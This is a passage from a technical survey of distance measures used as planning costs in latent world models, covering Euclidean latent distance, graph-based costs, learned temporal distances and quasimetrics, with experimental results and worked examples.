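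The maps also contain low-cost regions far from the goal. In one failed run, the agent stopped in a far corner of the starting room with 93 pixels still to go, at a position among the lowest-cost 5% of the map. In another, it stopped against that room's far wall with 109 pixels to go, among the lowest-cost 30%. In a third, it stopped in a pocket beside the doorway with 83 pixels to go, among the lowest-cost 3%.

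These runs count as failures because the simulator checked the dot's true position, which had to be within 16 pixels of the goal. The success rates are therefore evidence that latent distance misorders positions, but they don't test whether a threshold on that distance would identify the right positions as successes. A tight threshold probably would, given the correlation of .91 close to the goal, but a loose one might not. The 16-pixel circle covers about 50 grid positions, or 2.7% of the total. A latent test loose enough to pass the 3% of positions with the lowest latent distance would have accepted the agent in the pocket beside the doorway.

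Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same pattern in a reproduction of LeWM. The latent distance between two positions stopped rising once they were about 80 units apart, and fell slightly beyond 120. On goals 100 steps away, 26 of 37 failed runs ended farther from the goal than they began. However, the latent distance kept rising in two of the four models Singh measured. These two reached 80% and 66% of the distant goals, while the other two reached 26% and 14%. The flaw therefore doesn't seem inevitable, but its cause is unclear because the pairs differed in several training settings at once and each model was trained only once.

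### How far the ordering can be trusted

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly latent distance gets worse at ranking states by closeness to the goal as the goal gets farther away. They took recorded states a known number of hops from a goal, where a hop is at most about one five-step move. For each state, they picked two neighbours, one closer to the goal than the other, and checked whether latent distance ranked them correctly, which guessing would do half the time.

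In PointMaze-Medium, a medium-sized maze, all six image representations tested were right 85% to 98% of the time when the agent was one hop from the goal. At six hops, they were right only 52% to 65% of the time, and at twelve hops LeWM was right 44% of the time. One of the six was a shrunken version of the raw pixels, with no learned encoder, so LeWM's training can't be the only cause of the decline. The pixel version gets worse with distance because, if two images each show a dot on a plain background and the dots' positions don't overlap, the images differ by the same amount whether the dots are ten pixels apart or a hundred.

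Mylonas and Spyropoulos saw misleading cost maps with two frozen pretrained encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2. They then trained a small adapter on the order of observations in their planner's own runs. The adapter changed only the distance, and the encoder, world model and search settings stayed the same. In a two-room task, success on goals in the opposite room rose from 6 of 25 to 24 of 25, so the original distance must have caused most of the earlier failures.

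Manipulation tasks have a further problem, which Sakib and colleagues call a failure of focus. In nine tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, they varied the positions of a simulated robot's hand and an object independently. Moving only the hand by 5 cm added 2.6 to 14 times as much to the planner's latent distance as leaving the object off target by its full success tolerance. This error is present at the goal, so it does affect the success set. A latent threshold loose enough to accept a 5 cm hand error can also accept states in which the object has missed its target, much as the gripper encoder's ellipse included large block errors. With this distance, the planner solved none of 72 test episodes, even when the simulator supplied perfect predictions.

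The agent solved 65 of the 72 episodes with the same distance when Sakib and colleagues replaced the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of that episode. When the arm follows the poses from a recorded push, the object also moves as recorded. This success rate is an upper bound, since a deployed robot wouldn't have the demonstration.

### Distance along a curved surface

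Hu et al. found that LeWM encodes the dot's position in Two-Room almost perfectly, so the misordering must come from using Euclidean distance to compare the encodings. You et al. compared alternatives by compressing the encodings of all the grid positions to two dimensions with five standard methods. Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP build their maps from each point's nearest neighbours. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions of greatest variance, and metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) preserves every pairwise Euclidean distance as closely as possible.

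The neighbour-based methods recovered the layout of the two rooms, apart from some smooth stretching. Distances on their maps had Spearman correlations of .81, .83 and .92 with real distances. PCA and MDS folded the rooms onto themselves and reached only .52 and .32.

You et al. infer that LeWM's latents lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the 192-dimensional latent space. On a curved shape such as a horseshoe, the tips are close together in a straight line but far apart along the metal. Over a short stretch the metal is nearly straight, so the two distances nearly agree, which would explain why the Euclidean distance works near the goal. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), a model recovered actions from pairs of consecutive latents almost perfectly ($R^2 = .993$) but planned poorly when its path was a straight line from the start latent to the goal latent,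 which fits the inference that the manifold is curved.

Curvature may not be the whole explanation, though. Singh recovered the dot's position from frozen encodings with a linear readout ($R^2 = .99$). A planner that minimised the distance between decoded positions reached 88% of goals 100 steps away, up from 26%. So in that model, a flat projection also unfolds the rooms. PCA would miss this projection if the directions that hold the position have little variance and therefore contribute little to the latent distance. The two explanations are compatible, because a surface can curve through dimensions that the readout discards. Training the readout requires true positions, whereas distance along the surface can be estimated from unlabelled images.

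### The Neighborhood Graph Cost

You and colleagues estimate that distance with the Neighborhood Graph Cost (NGC). It leaves the encoder, the predictor and the search as they are and replaces only the planning cost. The preparation happens once per encoder:

1. Encode 5,000 training images, each from a different episode. Their latents $v_1, \dots, v_{5000}$ are the nodes of a graph.
2. Join two nodes with an edge if each is among the other's 15 nearest nodes. The length of the edge is the Euclidean distance between them. If the graph is in separate pieces, add the shortest edge that joins two of them, and repeat until it is connected.
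3. Compute $D_{ij}$, the length of the shortest path through the graph from node $i$ to node $j$, for every pair.

During planning, NGC attaches the latent goal $z_g$ to its four nearest nodes, and does the same for $q$, the last latent that the world model predicts for a candidate plan. The cost of the plan is

$$C(q, z_g) = \begin{cases} \lVert q - z_g \rVert & \text{if } \lVert q - z_g \rVert \le \min(\rho_q, \rho_g) \\[4pt] \min_{i,j}\big[\lVert q - v_i \rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - z_g \rVert\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

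where $i$ runs over the four nodes nearest to $q$ and $j$ over the four nearest to $z_g$. The radii $\rho_q$ and $\rho_g$ are the distances from $q$ and $z_g$ to their own 15th-nearest nodes. If the two latents are in each other's neighbourhood, NGC uses the plain Euclidean distance. Otherwise it adds up the step onto the graph, the path through it and the step off.

A graph with seven nodes in a plane illustrates the arithmetic. The nodes, numbered 1 to 7, form a squared-off horseshoe at (0, 0), (0, 2), (0, 4), (2.5, 4), (5, 4), (5, 2) and (5, 0). This example uses two nearest neighbours instead of 15 and attaches each latent to one node instead of four. Node 1's nearest neighbours are nodes 2 and 3, but node 3's are nodes 2 and 4, so nodes 1 and 3 are not mutual neighbours and get no edge. The result is a chain from node 1 to node 7 with edges of length 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2 and 2, for a total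 length of 13.

Let the latent goal be $(0, -1)$, just below node 1, and let node 4 be the doorway. One plan ends across the wall from the goal and another ends at the doorway:

| Plan ends at | Euclidean distance to the goal | NGC |
|---|---|---|
| (5, −1), across the wall | 5 | 1 + 13 + 1 = 15 |
| (2.5, 5), at the doorway | 6.5 | 1 + 6.5 + 1 = 8.5 |

With Euclidean distance, the agent favours the plan that ends across the wall, while with NGC it favours the doorway. The local rule matters at the end of the trip because, without it, a plan that ended exactly at the goal would have a distance of 2, for the step to node 1 and back.

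A graph path consists of straight segments, so by the triangle inequality it can't be shorter than the direct line. NGC is therefore never smaller than the Euclidean distance. Replacing the Euclidean distance with NGC in a success test, with the same threshold, could remove states from the success set but never add any. Like any other latent distance, NGC can't separate two states with the same encoding.

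### Results and controls

You and colleagues compared the two costs on 300 start-goal pairs for each task and offset, where the offset is the number of recorded steps between start and goal. The agent had twice that many steps to succeed. The middle column shows results for a control version of NGC that replaces $D_{ij}$ with the straight-line distance between the same two nodes.

| Task and offset | Euclidean cost | Control | NGC |
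|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 25 | 91.4% | 86.6% | 99.8% |
| Two-Room, 75 | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher, 25 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Reacher, 100 | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Cube, 25 | 47.6% | 44.1% | 57.9% |
| Cube, 100 | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Push-T, 25 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| Push-T, 100 | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% |

The control tests whether NGC's gain could come from something other than the paths through its graph. The search might find plans whose predicted latents land near the goal only because of a world-model error, and such latents may lie far from anything in the recordings. NGC penalizes distance to the nearest nodes, which would discourage those plans even if the paths were useless. The control applies the same penalty without the paths. It helps somewhat on distant Two-Room goals and hardly at all elsewhere, so most of the gain comes from the paths.

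A second test removed prediction errors by running every candidate plan in a copy of the simulator and encoding the true final image. With 100 pairs per setting, NGC still had a higher success rate in this oracle test: 100% versus 19% on Two-Room at offset 75, 74% versus 38% on Cube at offset 100, and 36% versus 13% on Push-T at offset 100. Since NGC solved every Two-Room pair when predictions were perfect, its remaining failures there came from the world model.

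Perfect prediction lowered the success rate of the Euclidean cost on Two-Room from 92% to 84% at offset 25. You et al. found that in all 11 pairs that the planner solved with learned predictions but failed with exact ones, the agent stopped beside the doorway, 32 to 68 pixels from the goal. On a straight line from there to the goal, the true cost rises before it falls. They suggest that errors in the learned model had sometimes led the planner to underestimate the cost of moving toward the goal. With exact predictions, the planner minimised the Euclidean cost more faithfully, and the agent stayed beside the doorway.

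More search didn't help the Euclidean cost much either. Using four times as many candidate plans raised its success rate by at most 3.2 points at the longest offset of each task. Sakib and colleagues also lengthened the horizon in a variant of LeWM that scores each plan by its closest approach to the goal. Doubling the horizon raised success from 58% to 76% in Two-Room, but only from 6% to 22% on distant goals in PointMaze-Medium. This is what one would expect if the cost has a reliable minimum at the goal but is unreliable farther away, because a longer plan reaches the reliable region more often in a small environment than in a large one.

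### What the graph takes for granted

NGC assumes that states with similar encodings are easy to travel between. A wall can break this assumption, because two places may look alike in images even though the walk between them is long. In the seven-node example, a false edge of length 5 between nodes 1 and 7 would reduce the length of the plan across the wall from 15 to 7, making it shorter than the plan through the doorway, which has length 8.5.

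You et al. found such edges in practice. When they retrained LeWM with another random seed, one of its three graphs had two edges through the wall. NGC solved only 16% of the pairs whose shortest path used those edges, but 96% of the other pairs in that set. False edges are more likely when nodes are sparse or neighbourhoods are large, because a node's nearest neighbours are then farther away. Halving the number of nodes produced one edge through the wall and lowered success at the farthest offset from 96% to 73%, although it also changed other parts of the graph.

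Larger environments make this harder to avoid, because the table of path lengths grows with the square of the number of nodes. Sakib and colleagues estimate that a table covering all the frames they sampled from PointMaze-Medium would need 148 GB. Their reimplementation of NGC, which kept the limit of 5,000 nodes, reached every distant goal in that maze but only 24% in PointMaze-Large. Some edges in the larger maze were as long as 22.8 maze units, while a real five-step move rarely covers much more than one. They were comparing NGC with their own planner, but their version came within 5 points of the published results where the settings overlapped.

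The recordings also limit which goals the graph can handle. You et al. drew their test pairs from episodes that had trained the world model, though they kept those episodes out of the graph. They didn't test goals unlike anything in the recordings. NGC would still assign such a goal a finite cost, because it attaches every latent to its four nearest nodes and joins all separate pieces of the graph, so a finite cost isn't evidence that the agent can reach the goal.

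The graph also doesn't record actions, or the direction in which a change is possible. Its lengths are in latent units, so a long path may be quick to travel and a short one impossible. This matters most at contact. An image of a gripper holding a cube may be a neighbour of one where the gripper is a few millimetres away, even though the gripper can lift the cube only in the first. You et al. name this as a likely reason why NGC falls short on Cube and Push-T even with perfect predictions.

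Push-T gives the clearest example of a good ordering that an agent can't follow. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, NGC's graph correctly ranked states by the block's true distance from its goal pose 71.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for their own graph. But about two-thirds of the hops on NGC's routes moved the block by more than 15 pixels with no recorded push connecting the two states, and NGC reached only 11% of goals 150 steps away.

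Their planner, Graph Anchors, still uses Euclidean distance, but measures it to a recorded latent a few moves ahead on a route to the goal. Its graph has one-way edges between successive frames of a recording and two-way edges between similar frames from different recordings. With targets three moves ahead, the planner reached 30% of the same goals when both kinds of edge had equal weight. It reached 72% when a jump between recordings had three times the weight of a recorded move and no longer counted as one of the three moves.

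## What changes when distance means time to reach the goal?

A temporal distance is the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, whereas the path lengths in NGC's graph are in latent units. Under a temporal distance, two places on opposite sides of a wall are far apart even if they look alike, and two images that differ in thousands of pixels are close if a single action turns one into the other.

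### Time under which policy?

Defining distance as time to reach the goal requires specifying a policy. Let $d^*(s, g)$ be the number of steps the best possible policy needs, and $d^\pi(s, g)$ the average number that a particular policy $\pi$ takes. Suppose a robot goes from a table to a shelf in 4 steps in half of its recorded episodes and in 40 steps in the other half. Then $d^\pi$ for the recorded policy is 22, while $d^*$ is at most 4. If success means being within 10 steps of the shelf, a robot still standing at the table has succeeded under $d^*$ and failed under $d^\pi$. The result under $d^\pi$ depends on how the robot behaved in the recordings.

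Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, learn the time under the agent's current policy. Their method (DDL) picks two moments $i \le j$ from the same episode and trains a network to predict the number of steps between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(d(s_i, s_j) - (j - i)\big)^2\Big]$$

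The squared error pulls the prediction toward the average, which is 22 in the example. This average leaves out trips that would have continued past the end of the episode, so the estimate is too low for distant states. Hartikainen and colleagues didn't find this to be a major limitation in practice.

A more serious problem is that the average includes only trips that reach the goal. They illustrate this with two routes to a goal. The short route has one intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise gets stuck forever. The long route has two intermediate states and always works. The short route has a distance of 2 even if $p$ is one in a thousand, so an agent that moves to whichever state has the smallest distance will take the short route and usually get stuck.

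The proposed remedy is to penalise every step by the distance and have the agent minimise the total penalty. A risky move then becomes unattractive if it leaves the agent far from the goal for a long time. But the regression is never trained on a trip from the stuck state to the goal, so the penalty in that state depends on how the network extrapolates.

In a simulated valve-turning task, agents that minimised the total distance learned to turn the valve, but agents that greedily reduced the distance did not. The simulation was deterministic, so risk can't explain the difference, which Hartikainen and colleagues say they don't fully understand. On a real robot hand, the method took eight hours to learn to turn a valve by 180 degrees from camera images. A person specified the goal by choosing the best of several recent outcomes, ten times in all.

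The agent has to relearn the distance from fresh data as its policy improves. Under certain assumptions, this process converges to the shortest path. Until then, the meaning of a fixed threshold changes. With the same goal image and a threshold of 10 steps, more states count as success as the agent gets faster.

### Learning the shortest time

Value learning can estimate $d^*$ even if no recording shows the best route. A goal-conditioned value function gives the expected return from a state when the agent pursues a given goal. With a cost of one per step, the optimal value is $-d^*(s, g)$. In a deterministic environment it obeys a simple recursion, in which $s'$ ranges over the states the agent can reach in one step:

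$$d^*(s, g) = 1 + \min_{s'} d^*(s', g)$$

If one episode goes from the table to the door in 2 steps and another goes from the door to the shelf in 2, the recursion gives a distance of at most 4 from the table to the shelf, even though no episode covers the whole trip.

Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, build this idea into the encoder $\phi$. They train a Q-function of the form

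$$Q(o, a, o_g) = \gamma^{\lVert f(\phi(o),\, a) - \phi(o_g) \rVert}$$

where $o$ is the current image, $o_g$ is the goal image and $f$ predicts the encoding after action $a$. The exponent is the number of steps still needed after the action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a value of 0.81 means two more steps. Euclidean distance in this latent space therefore has a unit, and the encoder can't collapse, because images that are $h$ steps apart must have encodings at distance $h$. Failed trips also count. In the example with two routes, the short one is worth $p\gamma$ and the long one $\gamma^2$, so the agent takes the risk only if $p$ is greater than $\gamma$.

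The underlying reward is 1 when the next image exactly matches the goal image and 0 otherwise, so this method needs no threshold. But two camera images almost never match exactly, so the agent relies on hindsight replay, which replaces the original goal with an image from up to 32 steps later in the same episode.

In a maze with a wall, one trained agent reached the goal position after four seconds and stayed there with small oscillations. The learned distance tracked the number of steps remaining on the way, but it stayed slightly above zero at the goal, as if the agent still had a few steps to go. With a robot arm, oscillation around the goal caused most of the remaining error. Florensa and colleagues suspect that the arm oscillates because the images lack velocity information. An arm at rest and an arm swinging through the same pose give the same image, so the goal image can't specify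 that the arm should stop.

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, also set $V(s, g) = -\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert$, and train it on recordings of any quality. Their loss weights errors unequally, so that the estimate leans toward the best recorded outcomes instead of the average. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, and in practice they use ordinary Euclidean space. They give three reasons why the fit can only be approximate:

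- Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, while travel time may not be.
- Even symmetric travel times may not fit into a Euclidean space. Suppose three corridors meet at a junction, and the end of each is one step from the junction and two steps from the other ends. In a Euclidean space, the junction would have to be the midpoint between every pair of ends, which is impossible unless some of the ends coincide.
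- Training uses a discount factor, which compresses long times. A true distance of $d$ steps becomes $(1 - \gamma^d)/(1 - \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 50 steps become about 39, while 400 and 500 steps become about 98 and 99.

Discounting preserves the order of the distances, but it shrinks the differences far from the goal so much that learning errors can hide them. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) defines when a Hilbert space can represent a controlled process up to a bounded error.

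Because the distances are approximate, Park and colleagues don't use them directly to train the policy. They give the policy a unit vector $z$ and the reward

$$r = \langle \phi(s') - \phi(s),\, z \rangle$$

for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to $\langle \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0), z \rangle$, which is how far the agent has moved in the direction $z$. The input vector is then a direction of travel instead of a latent goal, and this reward defines no success set. To reach a particular state, a user has to find the direction that leads there.

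Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, take a different approach that doesn't count steps. They treat the states as a graph in which two states have a stronger link the more often a fixed policy moves between them. The encoder minimises the average squared distance between successive states,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

while a second term keeps the latent coordinates uncorrelated and at a fixed scale, which prevents collapse. The exact solution consists of eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, so this is called a spectral embedding. If the policy moves at random, the resulting distances respect walls. They still depend on the policy, though. If it rarely uses a doorway, few pairs in the average cross it, and the encoder can place the two sides far apart at little cost.

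Wu and colleagues found that this distance gave too weak a signal near the goal, so they used an equal mix of the distance and an ordinary success reward. In the harder mazes, agents with the mixed reward learned much faster than agents with the success reward alone. In some tasks, the goal was a position but the encoder took the robot's full state, including its velocities, so Wu and colleagues had to choose one full state to represent the goal. The distance reward was then higher for that state than for others in the same position.

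### A lamp that is one press away from being on

Suppose a goal image shows a desk with its lamp on. In the current state the lamp is off, but the robot's finger is on the switch and everything else matches the image. One press would turn the lamp on, so the temporal distance is one step. With a threshold of one step, this state counts as success. An encoder trained to reconstruct pixels would probably place it far from the goal, because the lamp's light changes most of the picture.

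Temporal distance makes a difference between states larger the longer it takes to undo. If the cup has broken, the distance is infinite, so the state does not count as reaching the goal at any threshold. In the gripper and block example, temporal distance would act like the block encoder, because the robot can correct a misplaced gripper almost at once but needs many steps to correct a misplaced block.

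How much the dark lamp matters depends on how the designer uses the distance. If the distance serves as a success test, the robot already receives the full reward while its finger rests on the switch, so it has no reason to press. If the distance were exact, a threshold below one step would solve this, because only the goal is less than one step away. But in Florensa and colleagues' maze, the learned distance still put the agent a few steps from the goal after it had arrived. A threshold tight enough to exclude the dark lamp could therefore reject every real success. Halving the control rate also doubles the time that a one-step threshold covers.

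A dense reward of $-d$ would still make the robot press the switch. With ten steps left, leaving the lamp off gives a total reward of $-10$, while pressing at once gives 0 if the reward depends on the state after each action. The robot would refrain only if pressing carried some other penalty greater than 10. A planner that scores the final state would also press, as long as the errors in its learned distance are smaller than one step.

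A robot that minimises temporal distance may again leave the lamp off when it can't finish everything. Suppose it must end either with the lamp off and the cup in place, or with the lamp on and the cup 2 cm off the coaster. The first state is one step from the goal, and the second is 15 steps away because the arm would have to grasp the cup again. The robot therefore leaves the lamp off, although a user who wants to read would much prefer the other outcome. Temporal distance measures how many steps remain, which may have little to do with how much the user minds what is left undone.

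### Temporal and cosine distance in LEXA

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) compares a temporal distance with one based on appearance in otherwise nearly identical agents. The agent, LEXA, learns a world model from images and uses it to train two policies. The explorer seeks out states that the model can't yet predict well. The achiever learns to reach images from past experience, using trajectories that the world model generates. After training, the achiever receives new goal images and no further instruction.

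In one version, the achiever's reward is the cosine of the angle between the current latent state and the goal's latent state. In the other, a network learns to predict the number of steps between two moments in the achiever's imagined trajectories, and the reward is minus the predicted number of steps to the goal, scaled by the maximum distance. One in ten training pairs comes from two different trajectories and is labeled with the maximum distance, which teaches the network that some images are far apart. This label can be wrong if the two trajectories pass through similar states.

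The comparison covered four environments. In Kitchen, a robot arm operates a microwave, cabinets, a light switch and other objects. In RoboBins, an arm moves two blocks between bins. In the other two, a simulated quadruped and a two-legged walker must adopt body poses. The success rates are averages over each environment's goal images, from three training runs.

| Environment | What the success test checks | Cosine | Temporal |
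|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | positions of all the objects | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| RoboBins | positions of the blocks, or of the arm in reaching tasks | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Quadruped | body pose | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Walker | body pose | 73.1% | 36.7% |

Mendonca and colleagues attribute the results to how directly the robot controls each part of the scene. The cosine reward favours matching the whole image, and the robot's own body is the easiest part to match, so the policy learns to match the arm instead of the objects. The arm can move across the scene in a few steps, so its position adds little to the temporal distance, which depends more on the objects. In the pose tasks, only the robot has to match the goal. They say the cosine distance is already accurate for these tasks, while the temporal distance has to be learned from scratch, which slows training.

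The results within RoboBins support the first part of this explanation. The cosine version did well on simple goals, and most of the gap between it and the temporal version came from the three tasks that involve both blocks. Slow learning of the distance can't explain the gap, since the temporal version had an extra function to learn and still did better.

The pose results are harder to interpret. The gap may be due to slow learning, and if that is the only cause, more training should close it. The temporal distance may also be poorly suited to these tasks. A robot can correct a bent knee quickly, so a pose that fails the test may be only a time step or two from the goal, and small errors in the learned distance could hide the difference. DDL, which also learns a temporal distance, reached 22.5% on Quadruped and 40.0% on Walker, which fits either explanation. Giving the agent a fully trained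 temporal distance from the start could separate the two, but Mendonca and colleagues didn't test this.

Two details limit what the comparison shows about the distances. The cosine reward uses the world model's full latent state, including its memory of earlier images, while the temporal reward uses predicted image encodings without that memory. The Kitchen test also ignores the arm's final position, even though the arm appears in the goal image, so an agent is not penalized for neglecting the arm. The temporal version might have scored worse if the test had required the whole image to match.

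### Time-to-Goal

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, isolate the distance more cleanly by leaving a trained LeWM unchanged and replacing only its planning cost. They begin by asking why Euclidean distance says so little about time when the goal is far away. Let $X_k$ be the encoding of a state and $Y$ the encoding of a goal that occurs $k$ steps later in the same recording. The average squared distance between them is

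$$D(k) = \mathbb{E}\lVert X_k - Y \rVert^2 = B(k) - 2q(k)$$

where $B(k)$ depends only on the means and variances of the two encodings, and $q(k)$ measures how strongly they vary together. The *temporal contrast* is the change in $D$ when the state is slightly farther from the same goal. It can't be larger than the change in $B$ plus twice the change in $q$.

Suppose LeWM's regularizer gave each of the 192 dimensions mean 0 and variance 1 at every time offset. Then $B$ would always be 384, and only $q$ could change with the time offset. $q$ would be 192 when the state is the goal itself and would fall as the state and goal have less in common. Once they were nearly unrelated, $q$ would stop changing, and so would the average distance. In 50 recorded runs each of AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) and FourRoom, Yu and Ye found that $B$ changed little and that the changes in $q$ shrank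 as the offset grew.

Their remedy (T2G) is a small network $f_\theta$ that maps LeWM's latents to a new space, where the distance is

$$d_\theta(a, b) = \alpha_\theta \lVert f_\theta(a) - f_\theta(b) \rVert$$

with a learned scale $\alpha_\theta$. For training, they take an anchor state from a recording, a near state that comes later and a far state that comes later still. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + d_\theta(\text{anchor}, \text{near}) - d_\theta(\text{anchor}, \text{far})\big)$$

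For example, if the near state is at distance 3 and the far state is at 3.4, the penalty is 0.6, and it falls to zero once the gap is at least 1. The loss constrains the order of the states but not the number of steps, so a distance of 5 doesn't mean five steps, and a threshold on $d_\theta$ isn't a time limit.

T2G ranked distant states better than Euclidean distance did. When two states were about 100 steps from the same goal and five steps apart, T2G identified the closer one 67.7% of the time in AntMaze and 61.5% in FourRoom. Euclidean distance did so 53.4% and 50.3% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

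The table shows planning success with LeWM's original cost and with two versions of T2G. One version averages the distance over only the last one or two predicted states, and the other, the dense version, averages it over the whole predicted path.

| Task | Euclidean | T2G, last states | T2G, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 58.7% | 48.3% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% | 42.0% |
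| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 4.0% |
| Average | 32.7% | 63.0% | 43.9% |

On Cube, Yu and Ye also shortened the initial planning horizon from four model steps to two, so the new distance may not account for the whole gain there. On the other three tasks, they changed only the cost, and average success rose from 32.9% to 62.9%. They also compared T2G with H-JEPA, which plans with a stack of world models at different timescales. Three-level H-JEPA averaged 61.7% but did clearly better than T2G on the two navigation tasks.

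Yu and Ye attribute the dense version's failure on Cube to the steps needed before a grasp. The arm has to approach the cube and position its gripper, and the learned distance to the goal may still be large in these intermediate states. A planning objective that includes these distances can favour plans that reduce the distance early but never complete the grasp.

An exact temporal distance wouldn't cause this conflict. After $t$ steps, no plan can have reduced the shortest time to the goal by more than $t$, and a shortest path reduces it by exactly $t$. A shortest path therefore has the lowest possible distance at every step, so it minimises both the dense and final costs. Useful preparation for a grasp brings the goal closer in time even if the cube hasn't moved. The failure on Cube suggests that T2G's learned distance doesn't reflect this progress. One possible reason is that the near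 and far states in training are always at least two model steps (ten actions) apart, so the loss never directly compares adjacent steps.

### Where Temporal-Distance-JEPA still uses Euclidean distance

*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains the encoder and the temporal distance together. It keeps LeWM's losses and adds a network that predicts the number of steps from one state to a later one in the same demonstration. For states from different demonstrations, a penalty keeps the predicted distance above a minimum. The distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back. Another loss term trains the world model to predict several steps ahead.

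Bai and Xiong note that the number of steps in a demonstration is only an upper bound on the shortest time to reach the goal, because the demonstrator may have taken a detour. So they rely on the order of the predicted distances more than on their size.

The trained model has both a temporal distance and an ordinary latent space, so the two can be compared as planning costs without changing anything else. The last column gives the success rate of LeWM with Euclidean distance.

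| Task | Temporal distance | Euclidean distance | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Reacher | 97.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Push-T | 69.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Cube | 77.0% | 82.2% | 68.0% |

For their main results, Bai and Xiong plan with the temporal distance on Two-Room and Reacher and with the Euclidean distance on Push-T and Cube. The planner behind the 14-point gain over LeWM on Cube therefore still minimises Euclidean distance, but in a latent space changed by the additional training. The small gain on Reacher depends on how the planner combines the distances along a path. In a single run where the planner scored only the final state, the temporal distance reached 74% and LeWM 86%.

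On Push-T, the planner surprisingly failed much more often with temporal distance than with Euclidean distance, even though temporal distance ranks recorded states better. Its Spearman correlation with the number of steps between two states was .91, compared with .79 for Euclidean distance, and it was also higher near contact. Out of 50 episodes, the planner with temporal distance failed about 14 times after the robot had touched the block and once or twice before. With Euclidean distance, it failed six times after contact and never before.

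Bai and Xiong conclude that local geometry is more useful than a measure of progress in Push-T because the task requires fine control of the block's position and angle. But switching from temporal to Euclidean distance near contact raised success to only 77.6%, so the temporal distance also seems to do some harm before the final alignment.

Yu and Ye's gain on Push-T doesn't directly contradict this. Their goals were 75 steps away instead of 25, and they used a different planner and a different temporal distance. With nearer goals, the ranking of distant states matters less, and small errors in the block's pose matter more.

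The demonstrations may also explain why good rankings led to poor plans. The correlations are based on states that an expert visited, while a planner has to compare the predicted outcomes of many plans that no expert would carry out. An expert rarely leaves the block slightly crooked and then spends many steps straightening it. If the recordings contain few such corrections, they provide little evidence for learning a large distance between a crooked block and the goal, even when the robot would need a long time to straighten it.

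## What changes when going and returning have different distances?

Florensa and colleagues and Park and colleagues both represent travel time by Euclidean distance, which is the same in both directions. Travel time often isn't. A robot can knock down a stack of blocks in one step and then need fifty steps to rebuild it. A quasimetric can represent both numbers. It is a function $d$ that gives every ordered pair of states a number and obeys three rules:

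- $d(x, y) \ge 0$
- $d(x, x) = 0$
- $d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$, the triangle inequality

A metric obeys these rules too, but it must also satisfy $d(x, y) = d(y, x)$.

### Why the lowest cost is a quasimetric

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) starts from the lowest possible total penalty for getting from one state to another, which is $d^*$ if every step has a penalty of 1. This quantity satisfies the triangle inequality. A plan from $x$ to $z$ that passes through $y$ is still a plan from $x$ to $z$, so the best plan from $x$ to $z$ can't have a higher total penalty than the best one through $y$.

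They also prove the converse, that every quasimetric is the optimal cost in some environment. Given a quasimetric $d$, let the agent jump from any state $x$ to any other state $y$ at cost $d(x, y)$. By the triangle inequality, no series of jumps has a lower total cost than the direct jump, so the optimal cost is exactly $d$. Together the two results form the value-quasimetric equivalence theorem: the quasimetrics are exactly the functions that can be optimal goal-reaching costs. A model that allows only symmetric distances therefore can't represent the true costs in many environments, however much data it is trained on.

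The theorem doesn't extend to the number of steps an arbitrary policy takes to reach its goal. Suppose a policy moves from A to B when its goal is B, and from B to C when its goal is C, but stays in A when its goal is C. The first two trips take one step each, but the policy never gets from A to C, which violates the triangle inequality.

### The ledge and the stairs

With a quasimetric, a goal $g$ and a threshold $k$ define two different sets:

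$$\{\, s : d(s, g) \le k \,\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{\, s : d(g, s) \le k \,\}$$

The left-hand set contains the states from which the agent can reach the goal within $k$ steps, and the right-hand set contains the states it can reach from the goal within $k$ steps. Swapping the two arguments of $d$ turns one set into the other. If $d$ is symmetric, the two sets are the same.

Suppose an agent's goal is to be on a ledge above a floor. It can drop to the floor in one step, or take four stairs, which it can walk in both directions at one step per stair. Climbing back to the ledge takes five steps. The last row of the table gives the largest symmetric distance that is at most one for every one-step move.

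| Agent's position | Floor | Stair 1 | Stair 2 | Stair 3 | Stair 4 | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the ledge | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps from the ledge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Symmetric distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

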